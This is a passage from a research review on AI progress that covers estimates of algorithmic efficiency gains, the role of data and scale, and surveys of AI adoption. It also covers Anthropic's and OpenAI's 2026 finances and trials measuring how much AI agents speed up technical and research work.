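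This figure measures how efficiently models run, while the others measure how efficiently they are trained. The two are related, since a smaller model is cheaper to train and run, but they can improve at different rates. For example, a developer can make a model cheaper to run by training it for longer.

Prices fall at very different rates for different levels of performance. *The Price of Progress* found that they fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of benchmark scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. It cites an earlier estimate by Cottier and colleagues (2025) that the price of a fixed amount of text from equally capable models was falling between 10- and 1,000-fold a year. The paper's own figures are lower partly because they cover the cost of completing a whole benchmark, and newer models write more text to do so. Meanwhile, the cost of running the latest models on a benchmark stayed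 flat or rose, because they were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning.

The highest estimates are for catching up with existing models. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a model falls after that model is built. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them. The median line implies that the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average implies about 60-fold.

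The individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so neither summary is very reliable. Scher's own forecast was 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. Readers of the post objected that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer. One reader suspected that a few inefficient models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had produced the result by making later models look efficient. When Scher excluded the two models most suspected of this, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

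Following should be faster than leading, because a follower knows that the goal is achievable and may know roughly how the leader got there. A follower can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but does much less to help a lab go beyond the best existing model.

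| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold (2 to 40) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, models at the frontier | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open-weight models | about 3-fold |
| Scher | Catching up, including post-training | 16- to 60-fold |
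| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

Anson Ho reached his best guess of tenfold after reviewing most of the other estimates, and says it might change from day to day. His guess is higher than the pre-training figures mainly because it includes post-training. The catch-up figure is the most relevant for estimating how soon a rival or a terrorist group could reproduce today's best model, but it is much less useful for predicting how fast the best models will improve.

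### Better methods or better data

Epoch AI points out that if algorithms became ten times as efficient every year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Yet the two have fairly similar designs.

Better data may explain much of the gap, as Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Developers trained early language models on raw web pages. They now filter their data heavily, buy more from specialist companies and generate some with other AI models. A model trained on cleaner or more relevant text needs less compute to reach a given score, and the usual method counts this reduction as algorithmic progress.

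In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), an article for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author named Han compared the gains from newer model designs with the gains from newer data. They trained small models on combinations of designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 one was equivalent to only a 3.7-fold increase.

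The gains from newer designs and newer data overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to 44-fold, but the newest design with the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest design with the oldest data, a gain of 1.57-fold a year. That is well below the estimate of threefold a year, perhaps because the models were too small to benefit from some of the improvements.

Tests on small models may also overstate the importance of data quality. A small model has limited capacity, so every poor document takes up room that a good one could have used. A large model has more room and may learn more from a big, messy collection than from a small, clean one. Patel and Han add that many of the design changes were valuable because they kept large training runs from breaking down. Such a change might save no compute in a small test and still make a much larger model possible.

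### Taking a modern model apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates the source of the 22,000-fold gain. The researchers replaced improvements in a small modern language model with older alternatives and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. The improvements included methods for tracking word order and for keeping the numbers inside the model from growing too large, as well as the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's connections during training.

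Most of these changes gave less than a twofold saving each. The separate savings since the designs of the early 2010s multiply to 21.7-fold, but the researchers measured only a 7.9-fold saving when they tested the changes together. Published estimates for three improvements they didn't test (better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and designs that use only part of the network for each word) raise the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a 290-fold gap to explain.

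The researchers then tested whether some improvements help more in larger models. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The LSTM, a standard design before 2017, reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, can refer back directly to any earlier word and is now the basis of nearly all language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. But the smaller changes made to Transformers after 2017 helped about equally at every size in the experiment.

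The other improvement that depends on scale is a rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed with a model called Chinchilla that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results in small training runs but different results in large ones. The 2020 rule was wrong partly because it was based on tests of only small models, so researchers needed more compute both to discover the mistake and to benefit from correcting it.

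Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute that large models used in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold |
| From the 2020 spending rule to the 2022 one | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that work equally at all sizes | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two rows account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data or the many improvements the researchers didn't test could explain the difference.

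The extrapolation is very long, from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 FLOP to the 2023 figure of about 10^22, a hundred thousand times as much. Few people have tried to train large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. When the researchers varied the key difference between the two trends by 25 percent in each direction, the first two rows still accounted for most of the gain. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the figure of 352.

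The paper may also understate how much algorithmic progress depends on scale. It counts mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each word, as a twofold gain at every size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold in larger models, and in both the gain kept growing with compute. But all these findings are about pre-training. Post-training for reasoning seems to work poorly in small models, which suggests that its gains also depend on scale, though nobody has measured by how much.

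### How extra compute can look like better algorithms

A toy model shows why scale dependence confuses the usual estimates. Let *T* be training compute, let *A* be the quality of the methods that researchers have discovered, and suppose that

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* any further adds nothing, because a model of this size can't take advantage of the better methods.

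If researchers have already raised *A* to 1,000 and a lab then increases *T* from 100 to 1,000, capability rises a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Nobody has discovered anything new, but the lab's model is now large enough to use what researchers already knew. An analyst who assumes that capability is algorithmic efficiency times compute will attribute a tenfold gain to compute and wrongly conclude that algorithms also improved tenfold.

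Real methods seldom stop helping at a sharp limit, and some help at every size, but the same confusion can arise with real designs. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year without changing the method. Compared with an LSTM of the same size, the model's algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year. But if mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain over an ordinary Transformer, a comparison with that Transformer shows no growth. A chart can therefore show rapid algorithmic progress over the past decade even if researchers found little new in the past year.

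The rate also depends on the size of the developer. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first version of the paper implied that pre-training algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over ten years, those rates would compound to about 58-fold and more than 9,500-fold. A university group with a few chips could therefore gain much less than a frontier lab from the same papers.

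### The "secret sauce"

If scale matters this much, frontier labs' lead should come mostly from compute and only partly from secret techniques. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release date and developer. Release date accounts for progress shared by all developers, and developer accounts for lasting differences between companies. The variation left unexplained by these three factors is attributed to the individual model.

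For models from the same developer and date, ten times as much compute would raise a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent. Shared progress over the period had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute, or about 3.4 times as much each year. For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. Its share rose from 77 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start of the data, to 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model at the end.

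The choice of models probably inflates these shares. In the data, the compute behind the top model grew almost 5,000-fold in about 19 months. But Llama 2 70B was well behind the real frontier, since OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. If frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would have grown only about 13-fold in that time. With shared progress of 7.5-fold, compute would then account for a little over half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. It would still be the larger contributor, as it was in the 2024 estimate, but by a much smaller margin.

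Technique matters more in smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent (after adjusting for guessing) fell 50-fold over the period, and Mertens and colleagues attribute the gain about equally to shared progress and to the developers' own techniques. They estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Two models from the same company can differ more than 40-fold in compute efficiency, so companies don't apply their techniques consistently.

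Some of a developer's apparent efficiency may come from other people's compute. Microsoft's small Phi models, for example, learned largely from text written by larger AI models, and the usual accounting of a small model's compute leaves out what those larger models used. Mertens and colleagues include high-quality data and teacher models in their definition of a developer's technology. A company that is very efficient by this measure might be much less so if its models had no larger model to learn from.

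### If compute stopped growing

Past progress may be a poor guide to whether algorithms would stall without more compute, because researchers worked on methods that need scale when they expected compute to grow. In a decade when the largest training runs grew about fourfold every year, a method that helped only in bigger models was well worth developing, while a way of saving compute at a fixed model size might soon be out of date. If chips had stopped improving in 2017, the same researchers would have looked for different methods.

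Forethought argues that if each increase in compute opens up new useful methods, the methods available to today's largest computers may be quite unlike those of the past. Someone who accepts that past progress depended on scale could therefore become either more or less optimistic about progress with a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved in 2025 even though training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

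One weakness of this objection is that many researchers never had access to large computers. University groups especially had good reason to look for methods that improve small models, yet apart from improvements in data and distillation, they seem to have found less than a tenfold gain since the Transformer. Further large gains of this kind may exist, but they are evidently hard to find. AI systems that do research might find improvements faster, especially in data, since a program can try many data filters on small models and keep the best.

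Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances for Epoch AI in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and concluded that the largest ones had required a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ideas can also fail at small scale but work at large scale. Training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, so a lab with only small models might have tried it once and given up.

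Whitfill and colleagues build this dependence into a forecast. In their model, investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress, so when compute growth slows, algorithmic progress slows too. This link is an assumption rather than a finding, and it excludes the possibility that software could accelerate by itself. It fits a period in which compute and capabilities both grew at steady rates, but so does the opposite assumption that algorithms improved at a steady rate independently of compute. Only a real slowdown in compute, or a large experiment, could distinguish between the two assumptions.

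The best available guess at how much algorithmic progress depends on scale comes from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. As Forethought summarises it, algorithmic efficiency grew about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 for a developer whose compute grew with the frontier, but only 155-fold for one who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second, so progress ran at roughly half speed without growing compute. Even half speed may be too optimistic, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from switching to the Transformer. Unless researchers make another discovery of that size, progress would be much slower.

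Algorithmic progress therefore depends partly on compute. People still have to invent the algorithms, and in small models better data and techniques greatly reduce the compute needed, even if training runs don't grow. At the frontier, though, perhaps half or more of what analysts record as algorithmic progress in pre-training would not have appeared without larger computers. Growth models that attribute all of it to research effort will overstate the return to research and the chance of self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of chips.

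How much algorithmic progress depends on scale also matters for anyone who wants to slow AI development. If algorithms improved threefold a year regardless of scale, a limit on the size of training runs would become almost ineffective within a few years, because developers could soon reach the same capabilities with runs below the limit. If much of the improvement depends on scale, the limit would remain effective for longer. Forethought argues that restraining algorithms while compute keeps growing would be harder, because good methods are easier to notice on larger computers. For example, if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might be a hundred times as efficient as an LSTM, and someone would soon stumble on it.

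## How widely AI agents are used, and whether use pays for development

Selling AI agents helps a lab build its next model only if customers pay more than it costs to serve them and the lab spends the difference on research, training or chips. The number of people who use AI therefore matters less than how heavily they use it and who pays.

### Counting users

Recent estimates of AI adoption in the United States range from 18 to 78 percent. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, attributes most of the gap to differences in who answers the surveys and how analysts weight the answers. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally and estimates that 18 percent of firms have adopted AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta weights firms by number of employees and estimates that 78 percent of the labor force works at a firm that has adopted AI.

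Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, fewer than 1 percent of firms would use AI, but more than half of workers would work at a firm that did.

Estimates of AI use also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. It then began asking about use in "any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing. After the change, the share of manufacturers reporting AI use rose from about 5 percent to about 12 percent.

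Other surveys also differ in whom they cover and what period they ask about. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to the Census Bureau's survey, which only about one firm in ten answered. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, leaves firms with fewer than ten employees out of its main figure. Statistics Canada asks about the past 12 months instead of two weeks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

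| Survey | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | AI in any business function | 18% of firms, or 32% weighted by employment |
| Real-Time Population Survey, cited by Allen, November 2025 | A worker uses generative AI for the job | 41% of workers |
| Statistics Canada, April to May 2026 | AI used to produce goods or deliver services | 19% of firms |
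| ONS, June 2026 | At least one AI technology | 35% of firms with 10 or more employees |
| Yotzov and colleagues | The firm actively uses AI | 69% of firms |

None of these figures is a count of agents. The ONS has categories for language models, image creation and robotics, among others, but none for agents. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) puts "virtual agents or chat bots" in a single category, which covers 28 percent of the firms that use AI, or about 5 percent of all firms. That category could include both a shop whose website chatbot answers questions about opening hours and a company whose agents process invoices from start to finish.

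IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports a company survey in which about two in ten organisations were scaling up software coding agents, rising to 31 percent of larger enterprises. But nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use in at least one business function, several times the Census Bureau's figure. The sample probably leans towards large or enthusiastic companies, so two in ten is likely too high for businesses in general.

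Most use is also fairly light. Only 10 percent of British firms that use AI describe their use as extensive, or about 3.5 percent of all British firms with ten or more employees. In the United States, 57 percent of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. About 12 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs every day in late 2025.

### Why an agent's task takes so much compute

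A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A chatbot that reads a 200-token question and writes a 300-token answer has handled 500 tokens.

Now suppose an agent has to fix a fault in a program. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and works for 50 turns. On each turn it writes 200 tokens and receives 800 from a tool, such as the results of a test, so the record of its work grows by 1,000. The model needs the whole record every time it chooses an action, so over the task it reads

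50 × 10,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + ... + 49) = 1,725,000 tokens

and writes another 10,000. That is almost 3,500 times as many tokens as the chatbot handled. If the task took 100 turns, the agent would read 5,950,000 tokens, more than three times as many, because the record would also become longer.

These numbers are only illustrative, and they overstate the arithmetic the chips do. Labs can store the results of processing earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the same text on every turn. The agent then fully processes only about 60,000 tokens, or 120 times as many as the chatbot. It still has to fetch the stored results from memory for each new token it writes.

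Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week and an engineer who runs agents all day may both count as users in a survey, although the engineer uses thousands of times more compute. Many business customers pay by the token, so their bills differ greatly too.

### What the leading labs earn

Anthropic published detailed accounts in the autumn of 2026, before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from press reports on documents it showed investors. The table combines data from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026), The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). An operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before items such as interest and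 changes in the value of investors' rights.

| 2026, billions of dollars | Anthropic's revenue | Anthropic's operating result | OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI's operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | −1.7 | 5.7 | −9.3 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | +1.0 | about 6.7 | −10.1 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | −0.6 | 10.0 | −10.9 |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier, and OpenAI's was almost three times its level a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue rose about 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters, but its growth slowed to 47 percent in the third. OpenAI's growth sped up to nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, helped by new models, more work on agents and what The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) calls aggressive price cuts.

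These figures don't separate agents from chatbots, but comparing OpenAI with Anthropic suggests that agents bring in a lot of the money. OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers. They make up only 8.5 percent of weekly users, which implies a total of nearly 1.2 billion. Anthropic nevertheless earned 70 percent more than OpenAI in the third quarter. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work.

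News reports often quote a "run rate" instead of revenue. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees. This came to about $81 billion at the end of October, while multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion. The run rate reflects more recent sales, but one busy month can inflate it. Anthropic warned investors that run-rate growth would slow, perhaps sharply.

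### How much of development customers pay for

For most of their history, the labs relied on investors to pay for development. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue of $13.1 billion, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue covered about 43 percent of its operating costs.

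OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion in the first quarter but used only $3.7 billion in cash. Part of the difference was $2.3 billion that it paid employees in shares. OpenAI also raised $122 billion in March, so it can continue to lose money for some time.

Anthropic's customers now pay for much more of its development. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates how the company divided its compute spending.

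| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Compute for paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use (at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Revenue left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing | 0.02 | 10.8 |

In early 2025, the money left in the last row could have covered about 2 percent of the cost of compute for training, research and internal use. A year later, it could have covered the full cost with almost $5 billion to spare. Use is clearly helping to pay for development, although Anthropic still made a small operating loss over the half-year after its other costs.

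Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes company accounts showing that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of June and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Over its whole history, it had therefore spent less than $10 billion more than it earned.

The margins from early 2026 may not last. Anthropic had ordered much of its compute 12 to 18 months earlier, and when customers arrived faster than expected, it earned unusually high revenue from each chip. Revenue per chip could fall if new chips arrive before new customers do. Price cuts would also leave less money for research, even if people used agents more.

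Customers might contribute data as well as money. If an agent writes a program and the customer's tests fail, a lab could use the record to train its next model. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their growth model, but that doesn't show how strong it is in practice. Business customers often don't allow labs to train on their data. Use can also help competitors, because some customers pay for a model's answers to train their own models on them. Anthropic has tried to limit this practice. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) points out that Anthropic's accounts don't show how much revenue the practice brings in.

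### Demand that exists and demand that investors expect

Revenue reflects current demand, while orders for future chips and the price of a lab's shares depend on what managers and investors expect. In November 2026, Anthropic and its founders raised $107 billion by selling shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). That valuation was about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, so most of the price reflects sales the company has yet to make.

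Existing demand has exceeded Anthropic's supply of compute. The company obtained $5 billion of compute through short-term deals, which cost much more than long contracts, and named this as a main cause of its third-quarter loss. It doesn't publish how it divides that compute between customers and research, so its own researchers may have caused some of the shortage.

Anthropic has also committed to about $901 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this was due within 12 months of the end of September. A year's revenue at the third-quarter pace would fall slightly short of those payments. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of the biggest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything.

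Anthropic's cash and the new investment would cover the next year's bills about three times over, even if the company didn't grow. But to recover the full cost of its commitments, it needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). It could reach that level if revenue kept growing quickly, but growth slowed in the third quarter. This may be because demand for products such as Claude Code is close to its limit, or because of the compute shortage or stronger competition from OpenAI.

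Revenue can also fall quickly. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers have no long-term contract, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. But most of the largest compute contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the chips. An exception is the deal with SpaceXAI, which either side can end in 2027 with 90 days' notice.

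Some investment in Anthropic is circular. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of the company and also sell it computing power, so part of what they invest returns to them as cloud revenue. Nvidia, Broadcom and other suppliers also bought shares in November. Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much demand for cloud computing would exist without the investment. This circularity casts less doubt on Anthropic's revenue, because most of it comes from thousands of businesses that don't own shares in the company.

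### The case for slow diffusion

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades rather than years. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's presentation of their argument, describes several stages that new technology passes through. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor with built-in AI. Some people adopt the products early, and eventually people and organisations adapt to them.

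Rapid progress at one stage doesn't guarantee rapid progress at the next. A model may pass a law exam, but a law firm still has to connect it to confidential files, decide who checks its work and perhaps change how it charges clients. Narayanan similarly argues that benchmarks can't show whether products are useful, because they test models. Electric motors, too, did little for many factories until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around them, which took decades.

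Yotzov and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. About nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Executives who used AI themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by just 1.4 percent in total over the next three years.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow, with most firms having simply bought subscriptions. They suggest that productivity gains may take time to appear in revenue, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies.

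The evidence that organisations themselves are the obstacle is more mixed. The barriers British firms have named most often are difficulty finding uses for AI, its cost and a lack of expertise, and well-managed firms are more likely to adopt it. But 41 percent of firms with ten or more employees reported no barriers in June 2026. Some of these firms already use AI, and others may see no need for it.

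The surveys are also retrospective. The American executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues answered in November 2025 about the previous three years, a period that included a long stretch when agents were unreliable or didn't exist and that ended just before Anthropic's revenue surged. A similar survey covering 2026 would better test what agents can do for a business.

### Fast growth from a few heavy users

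Coding is the clearest exception to the slow spread of AI agents. Programs are easy to check, and an agent can work with the same files and tools as the programmer, so firms need to reorganise less before they benefit. In the survey reported by IDM, 32 percent of organisations had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they thought they could build it themselves with coding agents. These decisions show a change in what firms buy, but they don't show that software built this way works well.

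Revenue has grown quickly even though AI use has spread slowly. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of American firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about fivefold. Some of this growth came from foreign customers and firms that switched from competitors, but a large part must have come from existing users spending more.

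Anthropic's customer data support this explanation. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900.

Both accounts can therefore be right. AI may take decades to change hospitals, schools and building firms, while a few software teams spend enough on agents to pay for the next models. Allen suggests that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, could justify the investment in AI. However, a lab that depends on a few areas is more exposed if one of them stops growing. Demand from programmers alone may not produce the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that Anthropic's contracts are based on.

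### Adopting before the gains appear

If 69 percent of firms use AI and only 11 percent report an effect on productivity, at least 58 percent use it without reporting a gain. Fear of competitors could explain this. A bank might adopt agents because its rivals have, in case the agents turn out to be valuable.

There are simpler explanations for adoption without gains, though. A subscription costs little compared with a salary, and many firms use free software, so they can try AI without expecting much. Executives also expect larger gains in the next few years, and employees may need practice before those gains arrive. In a British government study cited by the ONS, firms most often gave efficiency and productivity as their reasons for adopting AI. Allen points out that senior managers may also feel pressure to say their firms use AI. This would make adoption without gains look more common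 than it is.

Bonney and colleagues found that firms that use AI more broadly tend to perform better commercially. This might encourage competitors to copy them, but successful firms may simply have more money and better managers to help them adopt AI. Researchers could measure the effect of competition by tracking whether firms are more likely to adopt agents soon after a direct rival does than similar firms whose rivals have not. The surveys show that many firms adopt AI before they see gains, but without such a study, they don't establish that competition is the reason.

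## How much AI speeds up AI research

The labs sell agents and also use them to build their next models. The strength of the research loop in the growth models depends on how much those agents help. The most careful experiments were on programmers outside the labs, and most of the evidence from inside the labs comes from their own staff and records.

### Timed trials with programmers

METR (2026) has run two randomized trials of AI coding tools. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points, which implies they believed AI was saving them roughly a fifth of their time.

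That result applies to the tools of early 2025. The second trial began that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks and the new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Finding a fair comparison group gets harder as programmers rely more on AI.

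### Why people report larger gains

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

AI can increase researchers' speed more than the value of their output, because it changes which tasks they take on. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours in a week, spending 35 on work that AI doesn't help with and five using AI to build interactive charts that would have taken 50 hours without it. The week's output would have taken 85 hours without AI, so the researcher seems to be working 2.1 times as fast. But without AI, the researcher wouldn't have built the charts. If the charts are worth no more than five hours of ordinary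 work, the week has produced no extra value.

People also have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI. METR's own employees, who know how badly developers guessed in 2025, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

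Errors in both the trial and the survey widen the gap between their results. The trial was missing many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and the survey probably attracted enthusiasts, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. It seems reasonable to guess that AI made technical workers' output less than twice as valuable in early 2026, but the gain may be larger for AI researchers at the labs, who have better models and more compute.

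### Choosing experiments

AI research also requires people to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill, which it calls experimental research taste, on eight tasks, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. In each attempt, a person or an AI model described experiments in words, and a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the programs, ran them on a single chip and reported the results. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

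Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. If that expert needed 20 chip-hours to reach a given score and a model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert, and most of the difference was the expert's salary.

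The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so new models reach a good solution much sooner than old ones did. But their scores when time runs out have improved at a steady pace, doubling relative to the experts' about every 15 months.

None of the 540 final solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did the experts' solutions. Most of the experts combined known methods, as the better models did. The tasks may be too short to reward invention, so they can't show whether people are still better at it.

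Because the same agent did all the coding, the main result doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 could write and debug the programs itself. Opus 4.8 was about as efficient when it did its own coding as when it worked through the separate agent, which suggests that using a separate agent doesn't hide much of a model's ability. But the experts also had to work through the agent, and this may have hindered them more than the models, since people normally learn from their own code and logs.

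TasteVal also provides a clear score and fast results, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

The models also did not have to choose which problem to study. Anthropic has built a separate benchmark to test that kind of judgement, in which models compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experts often disagree about such proposals, which makes a model's score hard to interpret. Even on the final set of 92 comparisons, Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the official answer only 77 percent of the time.

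### What more spending on agents buys

TasteVal gives everyone the same small budget, but a lab also needs to know whether agents keep finding improvements when it spends more. METR (2026) studied this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

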